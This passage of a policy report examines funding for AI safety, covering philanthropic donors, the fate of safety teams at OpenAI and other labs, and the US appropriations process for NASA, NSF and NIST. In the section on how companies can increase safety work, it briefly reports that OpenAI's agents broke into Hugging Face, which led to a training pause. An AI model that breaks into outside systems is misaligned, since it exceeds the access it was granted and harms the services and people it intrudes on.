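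Some of the limits on Good Ventures' giving are legal. As a private foundation, it can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar in the field, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them. Coefficient wants to attract those donors, so it has some reason to estimate generously. Even the low end would mean that Good Ventures' restrictions leave a lot of good work short of money.

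Transformer expects donors from Anthropic to favor technical research and model evaluations over groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Some groups will turn the money down. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and says it is usually stricter in practice. The evaluators most careful about their independence may therefore still rely on the older donors, however much Anthropic's staff give.

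### Whether donors can smooth their giving

A donor whose assets far exceed its annual giving can keep giving the same amount through a market crash. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion to all causes in 2026, and $1 billion is less than 0.5% of the value of its stake in June. If the stake lost three-quarters of that value, $1 billion would still be less than 2% of what remained, and the foundation could keep giving that much if it could sell some shares.

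Moskovitz and Tuna have less wealth relative to their giving. Transformer's figures imply Moskovitz was worth around $10 billion in March 2026. Good Ventures gave roughly $800 million through Coefficient in 2025, so the fortune would last about 12 years at that rate, or six if it lost half its value. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion in 2026, though half of that is a one-time increase for global health. These estimates are rough and may leave out money the couple have already moved into foundations.

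Coefficient is also recruiting other donors. Its team for this work grew from two people to ten in 2025, and the money it directed from outside Good Ventures more than doubled. This makes Coefficient less dependent on one couple. But many of the new donors it hopes for will come from AI companies, so its income could become more sensitive to AI share prices.

A funder that can smooth its payments may not want to. Coefficient thinks that AI may transform society within a few years and that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years." It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. Spending quickly is sensible if Coefficient is right about the urgency, but it leaves less in reserve for a bad year.

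The best historical test so far is ambiguous. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, and that November Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields. But FTX had just collapsed, and Open Philanthropy wanted to work out how selective to be now that a major funder was gone. The pause shows that a rich funder may stop making commitments in a crisis, but not how much its own losses contributed to the decision.

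Better evidence would compare each funder's assets with its payments through a fall in the market. A funder whose assets drop by 40% has absorbed nine-tenths of the shock if its payments to existing grantees drop by 4%, and none of it if they also drop by 40%. The comparison has to use payments rather than announcements, and allow for a delay of a year or two while old grants run out. US private foundations must publish tax returns that list their assets and grants, so Good Ventures' returns could provide some of this evidence.

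A published spending rule would also help, because outsiders could check whether a funder followed it. Suppose a foundation pays out 5% of its average assets over the past three years. If its assets are $10 billion for two years and then fall to $5 billion, its giving drops from $500 million to $417 million, whereas a rule based on current assets would cut it to $250 million. Anthropic's staff donors won't have a comparable record for several years, since most of them can't begin giving on a large scale until spring 2027.

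## Safety teams inside AI companies

An AI company supports safety work mainly by assigning people and computers to it. Managers decide how many researchers a team may hire and how much time it gets on the specialized chips that train and run AI models. Computing time can matter as much as salaries, because many safety experiments involve training a large model or running one millions of times. Managers also decide whose warnings can delay a product, and a safety team may value that authority more than another ten hires.

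Managers can reverse decisions about safety funding from one week to the next, and published accounts wouldn't show it. Anthropic has had to report its finances publicly since it listed its shares, but US accounting rules only require a total for research and development, which doesn't separate out safety. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from company announcements, leaks and people who have quit.

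### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI came close to announcing a safety budget in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort a share of the company's computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

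The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the 20% was a fixed amount whose share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. For example, 20% of 100 units would be 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, alignment research's share would fall from 10% to 1.25% by the fourth year, even if OpenAI kept its promise.

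OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem, not just to the new team. It called the team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was also involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

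One of the six said that nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The 20% might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

That figure fits both what Kahn's sources said and the loosest reading of the promise, which gives OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver most of the computing power. This reading is hard to accept because OpenAI broke up the team after ten months. A better defense would be that other teams used a lot of computing power for alignment, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures showing this.

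Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. He had been the only team member with enough influence to secure chips for it. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If the five sources are right, the team's resources depended heavily on one executive's standing in the company, which outsiders could not have known from the public promise.

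The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### From Superalignment to Preparedness

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining team members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. According to Goldman (2024), it merged their work into its broader research.

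Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described a different approach to safety, in which they wanted to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about making future models safe. Their statement didn't address his complaint about computing power.

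By August 2024, nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as any person, had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2024). He had quit that April because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle powerful AI responsibly. Some of those who left continued the same kind of work elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work after Leike, both went to Anthropic, so their departures were a smaller loss to the field than to OpenAI's safety effort.

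In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and the others moved to different teams. Brundage thought he could have more influence from outside and wanted more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams, while Joshua Achiam, who led it, became "chief futurist." He resigned that July. According to Data Phoenix, the team's job was largely to explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public. Gizmodo describes it as apparently the successor to Superalignment, though the two teams did different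 work. Disbanding Mission Alignment probably did little to reduce OpenAI's technical safety research.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems, left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen said publicly that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

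A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

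The two accounts differ less than they seem to. As TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes, OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The disagreement is over whether people in different teams who report to the same executive still make up a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the former head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

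That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. In early October David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned and published an essay calling the company's culture broken.

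Aleksander Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team from 2023 until mid-2024, when the company moved him to research on AI reasoning. He left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced his return in October. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he had wanted to make AI more useful but came to think that safety had to become a central priority. He will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked him to come back.

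### Whether OpenAI is typical

Other large companies have broken up similar teams. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in 2022. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said that it was investing more in responsible AI overall. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group that builds generative AI products. Its reason, much like the one OpenAI gave later, was that safety staff should work closer to the products.

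These cases show that safety teams elsewhere are vulnerable too, but the comparison is imperfect. Both teams worked largely on fairness and on harms from existing products, which this report does not count as AI safety.

Google DeepMind is a closer match to OpenAI because it has long had a team working on the risks of AGI. That team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. During those same months, OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff. Google DeepMind was under similar competitive pressure, so competition between AI companies can't fully explain the staff losses at OpenAI.

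OpenAI also reorganizes teams unrelated to safety. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, reports that in November 2026 the company moved its robotics staff into broader research and product groups and said this would speed up their work. It has also closed its video app, Sora. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) groups the safety departures of that summer with those of the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, as the company prepared to go public.

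The wider turnover weakens the argument that OpenAI singled out safety in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the Superalignment team failed to get its computing power in 2023, when OpenAI had publicly called that work a priority.

### How companies can increase safety work

A company can also add to its safety work much faster than a government could. In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each earns $400,000 a year, and benefits, offices and computing double the cost, those engineers cost $120 million a year. That is more than the $111 million counted for AI safety work outside the labs in 2024. The salary is a guess, and much work on reliability and privacy is ordinary product engineering, so perhaps only a fraction of the $120 million should count as AI safety spending. Anthropic could move the engineers back at any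 time.

OpenAI went further and paused some of its own training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause and new security protocols in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company also held back parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model to reach the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's safety framework, while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorized actions.

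Making training conditional on safeguards can help safety work more than a larger budget. If a company can't continue training a model until its safeguards pass a test, every executive who wants the model has a reason to give the people building the safeguards more staff and chips. When the company removes the condition, executives lose that reason, even if the safety budget stays the same.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise could have left a cautious company behind while its rivals carried on, which might not have made anyone safer. But the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic believes it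 is, so safety staff can rely less on the company to pause in a close race.

Both companies weakened their formal safety arrangements before taking stronger action. Anthropic dropped its promise in February and moved the engineers in August, while OpenAI reportedly split up Preparedness in July and paused training a few weeks later. Their promises and organization charts in early 2026 would have been poor guides to what they did that summer. Serious incidents probably had more influence, and a safety team can't plan its hiring around them.

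### Money for outside researchers

AI companies also pay for safety research at universities and nonprofits. In December 2023, OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. The program offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. The $9.9 million from OpenAI in the 2024 count of the field's funding is almost certainly this program. If so, nearly all of the $10 million went to outside researchers in 2024, the year OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team.

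OpenAI doesn't appear to have held a second round of fast grants. In February 2026 it gave about $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. A researcher whose fast grant ended in 2025 could apply there, but that fund has its own priorities.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists such as Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave out about $3 million in 2024, and in 2025 the forum took over running it from an outside institute. The fund has made more grants since, but the companies don't seem to have announced another contribution on the same scale. Spreading the initial money over several years gives applicants a steadier supply of grants for a while, but the fund still needs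 new money to continue.

The companies could easily afford to renew both programs. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $40 billion by August 2026, and at that rate $10 million is about two hours' revenue. Renewal therefore depends almost entirely on whether a company's managers want it. The much larger sums expected from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's staff are separate from these company budgets.

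### What a dissolved team proves

Outsiders who learn that a company has broken up a safety team still don't know how much safety work the company has lost. Suppose a company moves a team of 25 into its product groups, where each person spends two days a week on the old research. The company can truthfully say that it laid off nobody and that all 25 still work on safety, but it now has the equivalent of 10 full-time researchers. Its organization chart would look the same if all 25 had stayed on the research full time and their new managers had gotten them five times as many chips.

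There are good arguments for spreading safety staff across a company's teams. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the case for moving the Superalignment researchers into OpenAI's main research group, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. TNW makes a similar case about Preparedness. Warnings can go unread in a central team, and a specialist who works beside the engineers may catch a problem earlier.

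The strongest argument for a separate safety team is that it can have the authority to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, so regulators, reporters and staff know whom to hold responsible. A specialist inside a product group has a manager who wants the product to ship. OpenAI partly addressed this objection by naming Jain as the person in charge, but it remains unclear whether she can stop a launch that Glaese and Chen support.

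The evidence from former employees is valuable but uneven. Leike joined a competitor, and the three fired researchers are in dispute with OpenAI. But people with complaints also had strong reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 Kahn reported that departing staff had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never used it, and the company was changing its paperwork. The evidence that the Superalignment team was short of computing power is still strong, because several people gave matching accounts and OpenAI offered no figures to contradict them. There is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's total safety effort shrank after 2024.

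OpenAI's publications show that some safety work has continued. Its *Safety* page lists a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on 9 November 2026. The page also lists new protections for teenagers and an update on violence prevention, so the number of entries does not measure work on catastrophic risks. A company could also publish more while spending less, or do its most important safety work in secret.

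Outside inspectors may eventually be able to see more. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access to its offices and internal systems similar to an employee's, excluding details of how its models are designed. OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. People with that much access could check a yearly figure for safety staff or computing power if a company agreed to publish one, although neither arrangement is an audit of spending. The figure would need a fixed definition so that a company couldn't inflate it by relabeling product work as safety work.

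## How a congressional appropriation works and where it can fail

A federal research budget is harder to change than a company safety team's budget because the money goes through several steps before anyone can spend it. The president proposes a sum, committees in both chambers of Congress write bills, and the two chambers must pass the same text. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then releases the money to an agency, which awards it to a laboratory and pays the laboratory's costs. Since the start of 2025, researchers have had problems at almost every step.

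### From the president's request to a law

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major funder of basic research at universities. The budget process behind a grant it awarded to a laboratory in the spring of 2026 began a year earlier, with the president's request for fiscal 2026. The White House asked for about $3.9 billion for NSF, down from roughly $9.1 billion in fiscal 2025. If Congress had agreed, the laboratory would probably not have received the grant.

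A request has no legal force, but agencies plan around it. Kiraly reports that officials used the fiscal 2026 request to shrink NASA's competitive research programs and to draw up plans for ending 19 space missions already in flight. The White House said the next request, released on 3 April 2026, would end more than 40 science missions, but it named only a handful. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) compared the request with earlier budget documents and counted 53 missions that no longer had a budget line, nearly half of NASA's science portfolio. Some of them may have moved into larger budget lines. NASA did not answer when the Planetary Society, where Dreier works, asked it to confirm the list.

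The House and Senate appropriations committees each divide the annual budget into 12 bills. The bill for commerce, justice and science funds NASA, NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committees also write reports with instructions for how agencies should divide the money. Kiraly notes that the fiscal 2026 act gave these instructions the force of law and requires NASA to spend "no less than" the stated amount on each science division.

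The amount a committee proposes is often a starting point for negotiation. For fiscal 2026, the House committee proposed $6.0 billion for NASA science and the Senate committee $7.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the final act provided $7.25 billion. The House passed the act by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026, in the fourth month of the fiscal year, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later.

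### When the law is late

Congress has finished all its regular appropriations bills on time in only four years since the 1970s, most recently for fiscal 1997. When the bills are late, agencies usually work under a continuing resolution. This stopgap holds funding at last year's rate and generally bars new programs, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026). A team hoping for money from a new program therefore has to wait, though a laboratory with an existing grant may be little affected.

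Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap. In late November 2026 OMB sent Congress a list of anomalies for a stopgap running to 31 March. The list includes $2 billion more for Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A program the White House favors is therefore more likely to grow during a stopgap than one it wants to cut.

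A cut does more damage the later in the fiscal year it arrives. Suppose Congress extends the current stopgap to 31 March 2027 and then adopts the House committee's figure of $7.0 billion for NSF, which is 20% below the fiscal 2026 level of $8.75 billion. Spending evenly at the old rate, NSF would have used $4.36 billion in the first 182 days. Only $2.64 billion would remain for the other 183, so spending in the second half would have to fall by about 40%. To avoid this, managers may hold back awards during a stopgap, which leaves laboratories short of money even if Congress never makes the cut.

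If a stopgap expires before Congress passes another, agencies without money shut down, sending many employees home and making no new awards. According to Mondaq, agencies with unspent money and contractors with available funding may keep working, though the officials who approve invoices and changes may be absent.

A shutdown can also affect a single department. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security lacked funding from 14 February to 30 April 2026, the longest lapse on record for a federal department, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). NASA and NSF kept their funding because Congress had passed their bill in January.

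### How long an agency can keep the money

The Senate committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $590 million for the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. The agency would have until 30 September 2028 to commit $102 million of this. The other $488 million is one-year money, which it would have to commit within fiscal 2027. After one-year money expires, an agency can't make new commitments, but it has five more years to pay bills on existing ones.

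In July 2025 Congress passed a large tax and spending law that gave NASA about $10 billion, mostly for human spaceflight, to use by the end of fiscal 2032. The law also sets a schedule for some of the spending. For example, NASA must commit at least $250 million of the $1.25 billion for the International Space Station in each fiscal year from 2025 to 2029. This is much closer to a multi-year budget than NASA's ordinary two-year science money, because Congress has already approved the money for later years.

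The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account receives no-year money. Each year's act provides a new sum "to remain available until expended."

### How the White House can hold money back

After a bill becomes law, OMB apportions each appropriation, dividing it by quarter, by project or in some other way. An agency can't commit money until OMB has apportioned it. Apportionment is mainly meant to stop agencies from running out of money before the year ends, but it also lets a slow or hostile budget office delay spending. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called appropriations "a ceiling, not a floor," meaning that the government can spend less than Congress appropriates.

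Congress limited this power in the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money on programs he disliked. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation must send Congress a special message. The administration may then freeze the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session while Congress considers a bill to rescind it. Senators can't filibuster that bill, so it needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) reports that Congress approved about $9 billion of rescissions in this way in 2025. If Congress doesn't pass the bill within the 45 days, the administration has to release the money.

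A "pocket" rescission gets around that last rule. The president sends the message so late in the fiscal year that the money expires while it is frozen, even if Congress never approves the cut. President Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025, the first use of the tactic in nearly 50 years. He did it again with $810 million from 11 domestic accounts on 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year and with the House out of session until November. About $567 million of that was for refugees and other new arrivals, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

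The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers the tactic illegal. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) argues that the act allows only a temporary freeze and that the money must become available again unless Congress rescinds it. Vought accuses GAO of partisanship. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* also acknowledges that the agency's position has evolved since the 1970s. The text of the act seems to favor GAO, but Cato points out that it doesn't directly address a message sent with fewer than 45 days of session left. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation go ahead during litigation without deciding whether the practice is lawful. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in that decision, so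 the decision may offer less support for domestic cuts.

A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. In September 2026 it could have cancelled any remaining NASA science money for fiscal 2025, but not the money for fiscal 2026, which NASA can use for another year. No-year money doesn't expire, so the tactic can't be used on it, although the White House could still try to withhold it in other ways. Neither pocket rescission appears to have affected NASA or NSF, and Kiraly found no sign that OMB had withheld money from any NASA science mission in fiscal 2025.

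Congress could close the loophole. Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed requiring OMB to release money at least 90 days before it expires. In the Senate, Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley tried to pass a ban on rescission requests in the last 90 days, but Ron Johnson, who chairs the budget committee, blocked it. Some senior Republicans share the Democrats' concerns, so a narrower limit might get enough votes as part of a spending bill.

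### Grants that agencies ended early

Once OMB releases the money, NSF can sign an award, but it doesn't pay the whole sum upfront. The university pays its researchers and draws federal cash as the costs arise, often over three years or more. If NSF ends the award after one year, the university is reimbursed for what it has already spent but loses the rest.

Federal grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves its goals or priorities, if the award's terms allow it. Before 2025, agencies seldom used this power on a large scale. That year, the Trump administration ended or froze more than 3,800 grants from NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for medical research. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* puts the unspent money at about $3 billion, most of it from NIH. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers'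 demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026) counts 2,291 active grants, worth $2.45 billion, that NIH ended in early 2025.

Agencies later restored many of the grants, some of them under court orders. Grant Witness, which tracks the terminations, excludes restored grants from its estimates of lost funding. It estimates the remaining loss at $693 million for NSF in *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* and $518 million for NIH in *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026*. It recorded no new terminations or reinstatements at either agency in those weeks, so the wave of terminations had probably ended by then. The $1.2 billion total is well below the $3 billion estimate for 2025, though the two counts use different methods. A project whose grant is restored after six months may also have already lost its staff.

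The most important court case concerned NIH grants that the administration had linked to diversity, equity and inclusion and then terminated. Sixteen states and several groups of researchers sued, and in June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled for them, finding "no reasoned decision-making" behind the terminations. On 21 August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH stop paying $783 million while the case continued. Howe reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to terminate $783 million in NIH grants* that the majority thought Young probably lacked the power to order the payments, because claims for money under a federal grant belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

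By another 5–4 vote, the justices left in place Young's decision to throw out the internal guidance behind the terminations. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a court that can cancel the guidance must also be able to cancel the resulting terminations. For now, researchers have to challenge a policy in one court and seek their money in another. COSSA's *NIH Grant Terminations Upheld, For Now* notes a similar ruling on NSF grants the same month. These early rulings concerned where to bring a claim and did not establish that the terminations were lawful, but a laboratory that can't pay its staff may close before it can win its case.

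Terminating grants doesn't necessarily change an agency's budget. If the appropriation is still available, the agency can award the unspent money to someone else. If the appropriation has expired, the money generally can't pay for new grants, but budget tables still show the full amount Congress appropriated for that year.

### What the totals looked like from 2025 to 2027

Congress largely ignored the proposed cuts to NASA and NSF for fiscal 2026. Its committees have also rejected most of the cuts proposed for fiscal 2027, although the House committee would reduce NSF and NASA science substantially. The figures below are in billions of dollars and exclude the $10 billion that NASA received in July 2025.

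| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee | 2027 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 24.8 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| NASA science | 7.3 | 3.9 | 7.25 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| NSF | 9.1 | 3.9 | 8.75 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

Congress never passed regular appropriations bills for fiscal 2025. A full-year continuing resolution held nearly every NASA account at its fiscal 2024 level. The White House then proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% for fiscal 2026, but Congress cut it by 1.6%. For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed a 23% cut. It also proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half in both years, and Congress cut it by between 3% and 4% for fiscal 2026.

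Congress also rejected a proposed cut to NIST, which houses the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House's outline for fiscal 2026 would have taken about $325 million from the agency, more than a quarter of its core budget. The Senate draft for fiscal 2027 provides $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. NIST's total is a poor measure of its research funding because it can include large sums for buildings and for projects that members of Congress choose in their home states.

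NASA's total budget has stayed steady despite the resignations of 2025. Dreier reports that the agency lost about a fifth of its staff that year, and Kiraly notes that it now has fewer employees than in July 1960. But Kiraly puts its fiscal 2026 budget, including part of the July 2025 money, at $27.5 billion, the largest since fiscal 1998 after adjusting for inflation. The Congressional Research Service's figures imply a higher total, about $28.4 billion, because they include $915 million for construction that Kiraly's table leaves out.

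An agency's total budget can also stay the same while its division among programs changes. The House committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would give NASA the same amount as in fiscal 2026 but cut science by 17% and research on the Earth by 38% (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). The same bill would cut NSF's budget by 20% but directs the agency to favor artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other research tied to national security. An AI laboratory might therefore gain even as NSF's budget shrinks, at the expense of other fields.

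Inflation erodes a flat budget too. Kiraly estimates that NASA's science budget now buys little more than it did in fiscal 2016.

### Why Congress usually keeps last year's figure

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied decades of changes in US federal spending, most fully in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). They calculated the yearly percentage change in each budget category. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the changes were close to zero, fewer were moderate, and more were very large. The changes should roughly follow a bell curve if budgets respond smoothly to many small, independent pressures.

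Statisticians measure this pattern with kurtosis. To calculate it, they take the difference between each year's change and the average change, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the variance squared. The fourth power gives rare extremes a very large weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose one agency's budget alternates between rising 5% and falling 5%, while another's stays flat for 24 years and then jumps 25%. The annual changes in both budgets have a standard deviation of about 5%, but their kurtosis is 1 for the first agency and 23 for the second. Jones and Baumgartner found that real budgets behave more like the second agency's.

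They attribute this mainly to limited attention. Congress funds thousands of programs but can seriously debate only a few each year, so the rest get roughly what they had before. Problems build up in the neglected programs until an accident, a scandal or a determined group of legislators forces one onto the agenda. The correction is then often large, because it makes up for years of inaction.

Most bills need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, which lets many people block a change in funding. When they can't agree, a continuing resolution keeps funding at last year's rate.

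NASA's recent history fits the theory fairly well. From fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2026, its regular budget never rose by more than 5.6% or fell by more than 2% in a year. The $10 billion that Congress gave it in July 2025 equaled about 40% of a normal year's budget. Congress passed that money through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so fewer people could block it. But regular appropriations can also jump. NASA's small planetary defense budget had grown by more than 4,000% by 2019.

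The theory is only limited reassurance for a federally funded researcher. It predicts that large changes are rare, but not when they will come or in which direction. It also covers only the budgets that Congress enacts, and much of the disruption in 2025 came from the executive branch, which can end a grant without 60 votes in the Senate.

### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

In early December 2026, the bill that funds NASA, NSF and NIST is far from becoming law. Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its version on 13 May on a party-line vote, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-November. The Senate committee published its draft on 12 November without setting a date to consider it, and by 16 November had released drafts of all 12 appropriations bills. Akin's *The Midterms Reset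 The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the House has passed three of its 12 bills and the Senate none.

Negotiators are close to agreeing on a stopgap that would last until late March and replace the one that ends on 11 December, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. The main obstacle is a Democratic demand, unrelated to research, to restrict military action against Iran. Tom Cole, who chairs the House committee, still prefers a package that lasts through September. On 3 December the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%.

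A stopgap lasting into March would leave the final decision to the new Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January and are unlikely to accept the House committee's cuts to science, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

The next stopgap also matters for researchers who already have grants. OMB has proposed rules that would give political appointees a larger role in reviewing federal grants. Steptoe reports that the current stopgap blocks those rules until 11 December. Senior appropriators from both parties are discussing longer-lasting protections for scientific grants.

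## NASA's planetary defense budget since 1998

NASA began a sustained search for near-Earth asteroids in 1998 and spent between $3 million and $5 million a year on it for the next 12 years. The budget rose to about $20 million in fiscal 2012, $40 million in 2014, roughly $150 million in 2019 and nearly $300 million in 2024. Since 2016, most of the growth has paid for two spacecraft, one that tested how to deflect an asteroid and one that will search for asteroids from space.

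The figures below are in millions of dollars and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Part spent on the main spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | none |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | none |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | none |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | none |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | none |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | none |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | none |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | none |
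| 2016 | 50 | 50 | DART, 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | DART, 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | DART, 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | DART, 98 |
| 2020 | 150 | 160 (House proposal) | DART, 72.4 |
| 2023 | – | 137.8 | NEO Surveyor, 90 |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 | NEO Surveyor, 255.7 |
| 2026 | 304.2 | about 340 | NEO Surveyor, 300 |

The figures through 2020 come from Dreier's 2019 table, and those for 2024 come from NASA. This section's table omits 2021 and 2022, for which NASA had projected $150 million each, and 2025, when a full-year stopgap funding law held NASA's science account near its 2024 level.

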